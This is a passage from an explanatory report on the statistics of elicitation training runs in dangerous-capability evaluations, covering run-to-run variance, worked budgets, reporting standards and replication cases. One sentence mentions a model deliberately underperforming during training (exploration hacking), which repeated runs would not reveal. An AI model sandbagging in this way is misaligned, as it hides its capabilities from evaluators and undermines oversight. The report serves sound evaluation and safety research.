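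The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) applies to seeds but not to recipes, because it requires a random sample and nobody has a list of the recipes attackers might try. Recipes from one team also resemble each other, because the same people chose the software, the data and the reward. If the results of r recipes have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the average as r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ) independent results, so ten recipes with a correlation of 0.5 carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones.

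Independent teams help because they lower that correlation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a developer's failure to cause harm with its own model doesn't show that others would fail, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. To compensate, it recommends giving the red team (the people who play the attacker) extra advantages in tests of safeguards. It also recommends separating that team from the people who built the safeguards, or using outside partners, to avoid shared blind spots. Both ideas apply to elicitation too. A second team could work without seeing the first team's recipe, with more compute or better demonstrations than the assumed attacker would have.

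Evaluators can roughly judge when to stop by tracking how often a new recipe beats all the earlier ones. If the order in which recipes are tried is unrelated to their quality, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is 1/(r + 1) after r recipes, which is 20% after four and 10% after nine. The chance of crossing a distant threshold is usually smaller, because the new best may be only slightly higher. This is at most a guide to what the same team would find by continuing, since evaluators tend to try their most promising ideas early and an outside team may bring a better one.

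A model might also deliberately underperform in training, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) investigates. Repeating the run would not reveal this underperformance.

### The case for a single run

The most obvious good reason to make only one run is the amount of compute each run can take. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for its pre-training. Fifty-nine runs of that size would take more than twice the compute of the pre-training. Khatri and colleagues made only one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and estimated their margin of error from three runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

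This objection is much weaker for smaller runs. The OpenThoughts-Agent run described earlier took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Two repeats would add 2,200 GPU-hours, and even 59 such runs would take less compute than one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. If an evaluator assumes that an attacker can spend millions of dollars, and one elicitation run costs a small fraction of that, the attacker can afford to repeat the run. An evaluator who cannot afford repeats should say that the test covers an attacker with less money than assumed.

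A wide margin is a better reason to stop at one run. The trained gpt-oss has an 11-point margin on TroubleshootingBench. Dividing that margin by 2.33 shows that one run supports the repeat claim if σ is below about 4.7 points, as most published spreads are. The 3-point gap to o3 on professional hacking challenges would require a σ below 1.3 points, and evaluation noise alone could exceed that.

Comparison with a stronger model also has advantages. Because they compared gpt-oss with o3, Wallace and colleagues didn't need to translate each test score into a level of danger. They expected most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, which makes a result below o3's more convincing. And because o3 is a fixed model, it has no training-run noise. If evaluation noise on o3 is also negligible, detecting a given difference takes 7.8 × σ²/Δ² runs of the new recipe, half as many as in a comparison between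 two recipes.

However, the comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about o3. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They did not put o3 through the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss. If that training would have brought o3 close to High, a model that scores slightly below o3 without it could also be close to High. The two models tied or nearly tied on two of the four biology tests, which leaves little or no margin on those tests.

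Verma accepts a single seed when an experimenter can bound the result from within the run, such as a measurement of how much faster a program generates text. He rejects it for a 2-point gain in accuracy and for any claim that a method is stable. An elicitation run that ends far below a threshold falls between these cases. It can support a repeat claim if the evaluator has evidence about σ from elsewhere. But a ceiling claim still needs runs with other recipes, because low cost, wide margins and a stronger comparison model are not evidence about whether a better recipe exists.

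### Cheaper evidence about scatter

An evaluator who can afford only one full-size run can still learn something about how much it might have varied.

An evaluator can estimate how much a large run would vary by repeating a shorter run or training a smaller model several times. This works best when the small runs fail in the same ways as the large one. Results often vary less as models grow, in which case the small runs give a cautious estimate of the spread. At 10% multiple-choice data, Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, while models three times that size consistently reached the level of guessing. But variation can also increase with size. In their experiments on addition, the smallest models all failed on numbers longer than those in training, while some larger models succeeded and others failed. If none of the small replicates learns the skill, their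 agreement is no evidence that a larger model's runs would agree. Short replicates also miss any collapse late in training.

An evaluator can save compute by training once up to some point, saving a checkpoint, and branching from it with several seeds. If the shared part takes a fraction f of a full run, n branches take f + n(1 − f) runs' worth of compute. Five branches from the halfway point take as much compute as three full runs, instead of five.

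Differences between branches don't reflect luck in the training they share, so the evaluator has to decide how early to branch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that some of the sources of randomness can produce most of the scatter on their own. The study trained small language models from scratch, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five models are too few to rank these figures, and the data order varied from the start of training, so the study didn't test branching halfway through. In reinforcement learning, an early success on a hard task may determine what the model learns later. Branching before the reward starts to rise is therefore safer, though it saves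 less compute.

An evaluator can also take σ from a published study. *ParetoRSI-Gym* reports deviations of mostly 1 to 3 points across three training seeds, but on the same coding test, the deviation was 1.7 points for Claude Code's final models and 6.9 for Codex's. With three seeds each, even a fourfold difference could be chance, so neither figure is reliable enough to borrow. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, whose three seeds spanned 7.7 points, describes applying that range to other recipes or model families as an assumption rather than a measurement. It recommends repeating the seed before testing changes to the recipe, so that the experimenter knows which differences are too small to interpret.

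A borrowed σ is most useful for checking whether the margin is large enough for a single run to suffice. The evaluator divides the margin by 2.33 and considers whether the run-to-run standard deviation could plausibly be that large. A margin of 25 points gives 10.7, which is larger than almost any published deviation, so one run may be enough. A margin of 9 points gives 3.9, which several published deviations exceed, so the evaluator should measure the deviation directly.

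### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 GPU-hours, a full run takes 2,000, and the threshold is 50%. If any checkpoint scores clearly above 50% on held-out tasks, the evaluator can stop, because one success disproves the ceiling claim. Otherwise, a sensible plan would be:

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Eight short trials of 250 hours, to discard recipes that fail outright | 2,000 |
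| One full run of each of four recipes, two of them from a separate team | 8,000 |
| Two more seeds for each of the two best recipes | 8,000 |
| Scoring, with separate tasks for choosing checkpoints and for the final result | 2,000 |

The eight full runs might give these invented scores:

| Recipe | First run (%) | Second run (%) | Third run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | | | 30 |
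| B | 41 | 44 | 38 | 41 |
| C | 27 | | | 27 |
| D | 39 | 40 | 35 | 38 |

The variance between runs is 9 for recipe B and 7 for recipe D. Pooling them gives 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Because this estimate comes from only six runs, the multiplier for a 95% bound is 2.13 instead of 1.645. The upper bound for another run of recipe B is then 41 + 2.13 × 2.8 × √(4/3), or about 48%. The evaluator chose B partly because its first run scored well. This probably inflates B's average a little, which makes the upper bound more conservative.

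This supports the repeat claim for B if the results follow a bell curve. It doesn't cover an attacker who trains with B ten times. For that attacker, a cautious version of the same calculation gives a bound of about 56%. The highest measured score, 44%, is a lower bound on the ceiling.

The first runs of the four recipes have a variance of about 46. Subtracting the 8 that comes from run-to-run scatter leaves 38, so recipe averages differ by a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, about twice the scatter between seeds. Four recipes give only a rough estimate, but it indicates that the evaluator would learn more about the ceiling by using another 2,000 GPU-hours on a fifth recipe, preferably from people who haven't seen the other four, than on a fourth seed of B.

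## Reporting an elicitation run so that others can judge it

Calculating the upper bound of about 48% in the worked budget required eight scores, the recipe behind each one and a threshold fixed beforehand. A reader told only that "reinforcement learning raised the model to 44%" could not calculate that bound, and would not know whether 44% was the only score, the best or the last, or how many runs the evaluator had discarded. Existing rules and standards do little to prevent such incomplete reports.

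### What the rules and standards require

**European Union.** The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it is one way to meet the duties in the EU AI Act, and a provider may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

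According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3 of the chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the capabilities of potential misusers. Fine-tuning is one of the example methods. The appendix also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which could mean getting the same score again from the same checkpoint or getting a similar checkpoint again from the same recipe. The second reading is reasonable because fine-tuning counts as elicitation, but a provider that trained once would not obviously be in breach.

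The chapter also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider whose model falls far below a threshold could use this exception to defend a single run. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks, based partly on the Code, lists "appropriate safety margins" alongside reproducibility. The margin has to be wide compared with the scatter between runs, so a provider needs to estimate that scatter to set it.

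New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced its original text with an amended version, adopted on 27 March 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million deploys a new one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. The Act has no provisions on elicitation, statistical uncertainty or repeated runs.

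An earlier print of the New York State Senate bill, S. 6953-A, would have required developers to keep information on their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final text does not require this. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover training logs that were never part of the document.

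The final Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that trained five times and published only the lowest score as the model's limit might violate this rule, although the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state office that administers the Act may consider further reporting requirements, so it could restore some of what the amendment removed.

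*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for what developers should disclose about evaluations in their model reports. The standard's first version is a checklist for benchmark evaluations in chemistry and biology, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Benchmarks score a finished model, so a developer could presumably complete the checklist after a single training run.

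The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in 2026. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as preliminary practices for voluntary use, with comments invited until 31 March. NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), describes a statistical method for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores.

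The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine national governments and the European Union. In July 2026 its *Best Practice* (2026) built on the NIST draft with advice for outside evaluators. It recommends several attempts at each test item, error bars, separate data for tuning and for the final score, and a record of every setting tried and discarded. The repetition it recommends is repeated scoring. It does not cover agentic evaluations, but notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

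An evaluator with few hard tasks should reserve most of them for the final test and tune on easier ones. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 100 hacking challenges, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, and a single scoring on so few tasks can have a standard deviation of about 6 points, as in the earlier example. The Network adds that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than its percentage.

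A developer could probably satisfy all of these documents by training once and scoring the result carefully. A report will therefore include the variation between training runs only if the evaluator chooses to include it.

### What to report, and what each item reveals

| Item in the report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Claim and threshold, dated before the first run | Moving the threshold after seeing the scores |
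| Assumed attacker and budget | A test weaker than the attacker it represents |
| Starting checkpoint | Testing a different model from the one released |
| Recipe, including software versions | A low score caused by a bad setting or mismatched software |
| Every run started, including failed and abandoned ones | Keeping only the runs that suit the conclusion |
| Configurations searched | Too little search, or a best score inflated by a long one |
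| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Scoring a collapsed model, or choosing on the test tasks |
| Learning curves | Stopping while the model was still improving |
| Score of each run | An average that hides a failed run or two distinct groups |
| Training-run noise and evaluation noise, separately | Error bars that cover only the test |
| Refusals, time-outs and technical faults, counted apart from wrong answers | Mistaking unwillingness or broken software for inability |

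The Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting any data. This includes reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before the evaluator starts work with the model. For an elicitation run, the draft should state the claim with a blank for the score and a rule for what happens at each possible value. OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, which METR criticised, may have been agreed before any data was collected, but outsiders cannot check because they were not published.

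Readers need to know how many runs a developer started, because it could report only the one that suits it. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to report its lowest score, since a low score supports the release, whereas researchers are ordinarily tempted to publish their best run. Suppose the developer trains five times and the results have a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the lowest score will be 4.7 points below the mean and the highest 4.7 points above it, so a report based on the lowest run would understate by about 9 points what the developer had already achieved with its own recipe.

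An evaluator can make the same mistake in good faith by dropping a run as "unstable" even though it produced the best checkpoint before it collapsed, or by stopping a run early because the reward was flat when it would have risen later. For each abandoned run, the report should give the reason it was abandoned and the score of its best saved checkpoint.

**Configurations searched.** Raoof and colleagues show how informative a full search record can be. Before building their main training set, they compared 95 sources of tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 worked examples from each, and they published the whole ranking. At about 160 GPU-hours per model, the comparison took roughly 15,000 GPU-hours. The model trained on the top source fixed 32% of the software bugs in one benchmark, while the model trained on the bottom source fixed none.

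This was supervised training, so the numbers don't carry over to reinforcement learning. But a reader who saw only the lowest result would have badly misjudged the starting model, and the highest result alone would not have shown how much depended on the choice of data. Raoof and colleagues also set aside several benchmarks until they had finished experimenting with the data, so those experiments did not bias the scores on them.

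**Noise.** The method in NIST AI 800-3 can be extended to training runs. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can separate the variation due to test items from other variation. NIST illustrates it with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. An evaluator with several training runs could add a term for the run:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + d + v

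Here p is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, μ is the average performance of the recipe, d depends on how easy the task is, and v depends on the training run, so the spread of v measures training-run noise. Near a success rate of 50%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in v corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. With only one run, v is constant across the data, and the regression cannot separate it from μ, however many tasks or attempts the evaluator adds.

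Counting server faults, refusals and time-outs separately from wrong answers lets readers recalculate the score under their own assumptions. If 5% of attempts ended in a server fault and were marked wrong, the true score could be up to 5 points higher. Refusals need their own count too, since the released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test only because it declined to answer. The evaluator should decide in advance how to score time-outs, because excluding them can turn a gain into a loss, as it would have in the OpenThoughts-Agent run.

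### OpenThoughts-Agent as a model of openness

Most of these items are easy to record during a run and hard to reconstruct afterwards. In his book, Verma labels every number with the strength of its evidence and links it to a run manifest, a file that records what went into the run. He does this partly because he thinks the published results in this field come mainly from the small fraction of runs that worked.

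Raoof and colleagues went further and released their training data, data pipeline, experimental results and models. Their appendix lists the exact code versions they used and the full settings of the reinforcement-learning run, and it points to a public checkpoint. Anyone with suitable hardware can rescore that checkpoint to verify the published figure.

This openness also lets readers see the paper's mistakes, such as the conflicting learning rates and benchmark scores noted earlier, and ask the researchers precise questions about them. The same errors could have gone unnoticed in a vaguer paper.

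### When publication would help an attacker

Researchers can easily disclose everything about a coding agent because nobody minds if others copy it. If a model has been trained to plan a biological attack, the checkpoint is dangerous, and the training data and reward program would help someone build a similar model. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues only outlined how they trained gpt-oss.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations. The proposal has no legal force. The last column of this table applies the three levels to an elicitation report.

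| Level | What the Forum places there | Matching items in an elicitation report |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Method of analysis, main findings, public benchmark results, limitations | Claim, number of runs, score of each run, both kinds of noise, checkpoint rule |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, model enhancements in outline | Detailed attacker profile, outline of the recipe, learning curves, search record |
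| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Training data, reward program, transcripts, trained weights |

Most of what a reader needs to judge a run's reliability can be disclosed at the public level. An attacker learns almost nothing about how to train a model from knowing that an evaluator's seven runs had a standard deviation of 3 points. OpenAI could have published the number of runs behind its gpt-oss results without revealing any of the training recipe.

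The search record is more sensitive, because a list of what failed and what worked would save an attacker much of the budget that the evaluation assumes. High scores can be sensitive too, since attackers could learn from them that, for example, 2,000 GPU-hours are enough to cross a danger threshold and that the attempt is within their means. The Forum therefore lets some items change level depending on the results. Readers may then take any missing number as a sign of danger, so a developer should decide before training which items it will publish whatever the outcome.

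Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. If some items must stay private, the best substitute is to let a few outsiders examine everything and publish their conclusions.

Such reviewers need access to the trained model, information about how the developer made it, and enough time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss tests. SecureBio is more independent in at least one respect, since it has published reports separately from the developers on models it assessed before release, including GPT-5.5. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and further principles of its own.

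A reviewer with access to the developer's systems should check the list of runs against the computing records. If the reported runs add up to 16,000 GPU-hours and the cluster logged 20,000 for the project, the reviewer can ask what the other 4,000 were used for. The reviewer can also rescore a few checkpoints on the developer's machines, so that the weights stay there, and confirm that the evaluator applied the checkpoint rule to every run. The public still has to trust the reviewer, whom the developer has usually chosen, but a signed statement that the reviewer saw all the runs is much stronger evidence than the developer's word alone.

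A developer can also prove that it fixed a secret threshold in advance. Before training, it writes the threshold in a document and publishes the document's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. Later it shows the document to a reviewer, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. The document also needs some random text, or an outsider could discover the threshold by trying likely values until one produced the same hash. The developer must publish only one hash per evaluation, or it could commit to several thresholds and reveal the most convenient one.

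### A filled-in report

The following report concerns an invented test in which a model repairs faults in unfamiliar software. All the figures are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Nobody within the budget below can train the model to 50% or more. Deposited with an outside reviewer before the first run |
| Attacker | A skilled team with 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for five full runs, and published training methods |
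| Starting checkpoint | The exact weights planned for release |
| Recipes | A and B from the evaluator, C from an outside team that had not seen A or B. Settings and software versions in an appendix |
| Runs started | Six short trials and eight full-size runs, 15,900 GPU-hours in total. Seven full-size runs finished. One run of B stopped after 400 hours because of a hardware failure, before it had saved a checkpoint |
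| Search | The short trials compared three learning rates for A and three for B |
| Checkpoint rule | Highest score on 80 tasks reserved for this choice, with a checkpoint every 50 steps |
| Learning curves | Level by the end for A and B, except that the third run of A collapsed at step 410 and the rule selected step 300. C was still rising at the end |
| Final scores, on 200 other tasks | A: 36%, 39%, 33%. B: 31%, 33%, 29%. C: 27% |
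| Evaluation noise | Standard deviation of 2.0 points for one scoring, 1.4 for the average of two, which is what the scores above are |
| Training-run noise | Standard deviation of about 2.1 points, estimated from the six finished runs of A and B |
| Best checkpoint, scored again | 38% |
| Its 400 original attempts | 156 successes, 188 wrong answers, 44 time-outs, 8 server faults, 4 refusals |

A reader can check the main conclusions from these entries. The variance between runs is 9 for recipe A and 4 for recipe B, or 6.5 when pooled. The pooled standard deviation is therefore 2.5 points, including evaluation noise. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% upper bound is about 42% for one more run of A and about 47% for the best of five. Counting all the server faults and refusals as successes would raise the best score from 39% to 42%, well short of the threshold.

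The learning curves show that the result for recipe C is the weakest part of the evidence. C was still improving when its only run ended, and the assumed attacker could train it for five times as long, so its score of 27% is weak evidence of what it could reach. A longer run of C would be the best use of any remaining compute.

A correct report of the model's ceiling would say, "Training can bring this model to about 38% on the test, and none of seven finished runs with three recipes reached 50%, but a longer run of recipe C or an untried recipe within 10,000 GPU-hours might still do so." It would be wrong to report that the ceiling is 39%.

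## Replicating an elicitation result

A good report lets readers check the arithmetic behind a conclusion. It can't show them whether the scores are right, or whether somebody else could have taken the model further. To find that out, someone has to do part of the work again. People use the word "replication" for four different jobs:

| Check | What the checker needs | What a conflicting result overturns |
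|---|---|---|
| Rescoring: test the same checkpoint again | The trained weights and the test software | The reported score |
| Rerunning: train again with the same code and recipe but a new seed | Training code, data, environments and compute for a full run | The claim that the score is typical of the recipe |
| Rebuilding: write the training code afresh from the published description | A complete description, compute and engineering time | The claim that the described method, and not a quirk of the software, produced the score |
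| Fresh attempt: another team trains the same starting model in its own way | The starting weights, the test and a budget | The claim that the model can't go higher |

Only a fresh attempt properly tests a capability ceiling, because reruns leave every other recipe untested.

Two results can differ more without conflicting when the replication reruns training than when it only rescores the same checkpoint. With the first section's invented variances, 6 for evaluation and 46 for training, two scorings of one checkpoint should differ by less than about 7 points 95% of the time, and two runs of one recipe by less than about 20. A 12-point drop is therefore within the expected range for a rerun, but in a rescoring it probably means that something about the test has changed.

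### Rescoring OpenSWE

*daVinci-Env* (2026) introduces OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 software environments for training coding agents, and reports that its 32-billion-parameter model solves 62.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Raoof and colleagues downloaded the released checkpoint, tested it on only 100 of those bugs, and measured 44.0%. They matched the original temperature, context length and limit of 300 steps, and used a configuration the OpenSWE team had sent them. But they could not confirm that every detail matched, because the OpenSWE team had not released its test software.

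The smaller test probably explains little of the 18-point gap. If a model's true score on all 500 bugs is 62.4%, its measured score on a random 100 of them should fall within about 9 points of that figure 95% of the time. In Raoof and colleagues' results, every other model's scores on the 100 bugs and the full set differ by at most 5 points.

The remaining possible explanations are the software around the model, an error in the original figure, or some difference between the released weights and the ones the OpenSWE team tested. We can't tell from the comparison which is right, and Raoof and colleagues have not found the cause. They left OpenSWE out of their main table. One reason to suspect the software is that the same checkpoint scored 0.5% on a function-calling test where most models of its size scored above 50%, so it may work well only in a narrow range of setups.

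Nobody retrained a model here, and OpenSWE's model learned from worked examples, not through reinforcement learning, so the case has no bearing on training-run noise or on any ceiling. But it shows how a rescoring can mislead. If 62.4% is correct, a competent team with the weights and some help from the developers still missed 18 points of performance. If the capability had been dangerous, the same team might have concluded that the developer had exaggerated the danger.

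With a list of the bugs the model solved, anyone could calculate the original score on the same 100 bugs. This would narrow the question without further compute.

Hardware can also change a score. Raoof and colleagues point out that an attempt that takes an 8-billion-parameter model ten minutes may take a 32-billion-parameter model an hour for the same number of steps. They therefore multiplied the time limits by 2 for the small models and by 16 for the large ones, capped at two hours. Someone checking a result on slow processors faces the same problem even with the same model.

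Benchmarks can also change between the original run and the replication. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One model that Raoof and colleagues tested on both versions rose only from 40.1% to 43.1%, but the audit behind the revision found shifts of up to 12 points for frontier agents. Someone replicating a result a year later has to find the old version of the benchmark or rescore the old checkpoint on the new one.

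### Re-testing published gains under common conditions

The largest exercise of this kind covered mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) rescored models from many teams that had reported gains, mostly from reinforcement learning. The teams had used different test software and sampling settings, and some had scored their models once while others had averaged 64 scorings. The study ran every model in the same software on the same type of processor, with sampling settings tuned for each model. It scored each model ten times on three small competition sets and three times on three larger tests.

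The next table shows some of the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on a larger model's worked solutions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 2024 set has only 30 problems. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten scorings.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
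| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Open-RS2 scored highest of the three on the 2024 problems, 2.6 points above the starting model, but the standard error of that difference is 2.9 points. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, and was the only model in this group that Hochlehnert and colleagues judged to have improved robustly across benchmarks.

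Their verdict on FastCuRL is more debatable. They judged that its gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems and took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training had suited the older problems rather than mathematics in general. But by the same calculation, FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on the 2025 set with a standard error of 2.0, which would normally count as significant. The gain might well not be significant under a stricter test that also allowed for chance in which problems the competition included.

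The test setup also mattered. One Open-RS model's score on the 2024 problems varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Averages of ten scorings would typically spread over 4 or 5 points by chance alone, so the variation may be due partly to hardware and partly to chance.

All of these results come from rescoring existing checkpoints. Each training method still has only one checkpoint, so nobody knows how the methods would do if trained with another seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that the field lacks reliable reinforcement-learning recipes, which rescoring can't establish.

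The reported gains depend heavily on the starting model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not first been fine-tuned on worked solutions, the Oat-Zero recipe raised the score on a set of 500 problems from 64.3% to 79.4%. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. So a small gain on a heavily trained model, such as gpt-oss, doesn't by itself mean the run went wrong.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu later examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the starting model well below the official or standardised figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. This isn't fully independent confirmation of *A Sober Look*, because Prabhu worked on both.

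A ceiling claim depends on the final score, not the gain, so an understated starting score doesn't directly affect it. But if a run ends below what good prompting would get from the model before training, the elicitation has failed, and the understated baseline hides the failure. An evaluator should therefore put as much effort into prompting and answer extraction before training as after it.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the more surprising claims in this literature, such as that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset. It links the conflicting conclusions to how well the model suits the task. If that's right, a team that gets a different result from the same recipe on a different model has not refuted the original result, because the new model may suit the task differently.

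### Errors that a rerun repeats

Rerunning a recipe in the same software repeats any bugs in that software. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined methods that combine learning from worked examples with reinforcement learning in a single stage. Their developers had reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but the study traced most of the reported advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library.

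When a batch is too large for memory, the trainer splits it into smaller pieces, adds up the weight changes calculated from each piece, and makes one update. In one configuration, DeepSpeed silently dropped some of the pieces, so the model learned from only part of its data. The bug affected several popular training programs built on DeepSpeed and weakened the baseline in many papers. With the bug fixed, the usual sequence beat all five mixed methods on tasks like those in training, for both models in the study.

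Every run would have had the same fault, so more seeds would not have exposed it. Rebuilding the recipe in independently written software can expose it, and the study recommends this cross-check. In elicitation, such a bug would make a model look less capable than it is, and the training record might still look normal.

In an older case, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two published methods for keeping open models safe even after someone fine-tunes them (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). Small changes to the test, including allowing random variation between attacks, led to drastically different results and sometimes contradicted the original claims. The original test of one method had no randomness, so repeating it exactly would have reproduced the original result every time.

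Qi and colleagues wanted developers to limit their claims about such safeguards, but didn't conclude that the safeguards are worthless, since they may still make attacks harder. As an example of a limited claim, they gave burglary ratings for safes. One rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A ceiling claim with a stated budget and set of methods is limited in the same way.

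### What a fresh attempt adds

If a second team trains the model past the threshold, the ceiling claim is false, however many earlier runs stayed below it. For the result to count, the team must have started from the same weights, stayed within the stated budget and methods, and used the same test with comparable tools. Someone should also rescore the new checkpoint on held-out tasks. A result that meets these conditions disproves the claim even if nobody can reproduce the training.

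A second low score is worth less, and how much less depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that some recipe within the attacker's budget would cross the threshold, and that an independent team would find such a recipe 40% of the time if it existed. If the team fails, the chance that the recipe exists falls to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%.

Another failure, by a different team with the same odds, would bring it to 13%. But if the team has so little time or skill that it would find the recipe only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the 30% only to 28%. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a hurried, failed attempt by outsiders does little to confirm a ceiling, though a success would still refute it.

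Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can make a new attempt to elicit its capabilities, but a better result doesn't necessarily contradict the developer's estimate. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes its own weights for others to build on. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded that case, so the start-up's model could score far higher without showing that OpenAI had misjudged the attacker it considered. People who downloaded the start-up's model would be just as dangerous whether or not OpenAI's assumptions covered them.

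If nobody reports a higher score after a model's release, that is only weak evidence that the claimed ceiling is right. Few researchers have a reason to train a public model for biological or cyber attacks, those who do may not publish their scores, and a real attacker wouldn't. A refutation may also come too late, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can still restrict access or add safeguards.

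### Why OpenAI asked for a review instead

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss experiments rather than repeat them. The experiments required a lot of resources, as well as infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". Outside evaluations would therefore probably not have revealed the worst case directly, and OpenAI thought the assessors could better spend their time checking its methods and evidence. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the training.

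The argument is right about confirmation. An outside team with weaker tools would probably have scored lower than OpenAI did, and by the calculation above, its failure would have added almost no evidence. But the argument ignores the possibility that a weaker team with a better idea might have scored higher, and that single result would have settled the question.

It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's assumption of a well-equipped, well-funded attacker. If such people exist outside the major laboratories, one of them could in principle take the attacker's role in a test. If almost none exist, the threat is smaller than the test assumed. OpenAI could fairly answer that an attacker has years after the release, while an evaluator has only weeks before it.

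Reviewers catch problems that more training would not expose. METR's recommendations led OpenAI to correct a flawed test and add training data for a skill that mattered to the verdict. A rerun would have used the same flawed test and lacked the same data. Reading transcripts can also show that a model fails because it misjudges a time limit, which a score alone would not reveal.

Reviewers can't observe a run that never took place. They may suspect that a learning rate is too low, but only training with another value shows whether it matters. They can't estimate the spread between seeds from one seed, and they would be unlikely to notice a bug like DeepSpeed's by reading a description of the method. Review takes fewer resources and should come first, because a second run on a faulty test mostly wastes compute. But if the verdict depends on a gap of a few points, even after a good review it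 is still based on one run.

### What stands in the way, and who could do it

Compute is less of an obstacle than it seems. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a single processor for each rescoring, on a cloud service open to anyone. The OpenThoughts-Agent team trained on a public research supercomputer, and its run would cost roughly $2,200 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $200,000, which most university groups could not afford but a government institute or well-funded non-profit could.

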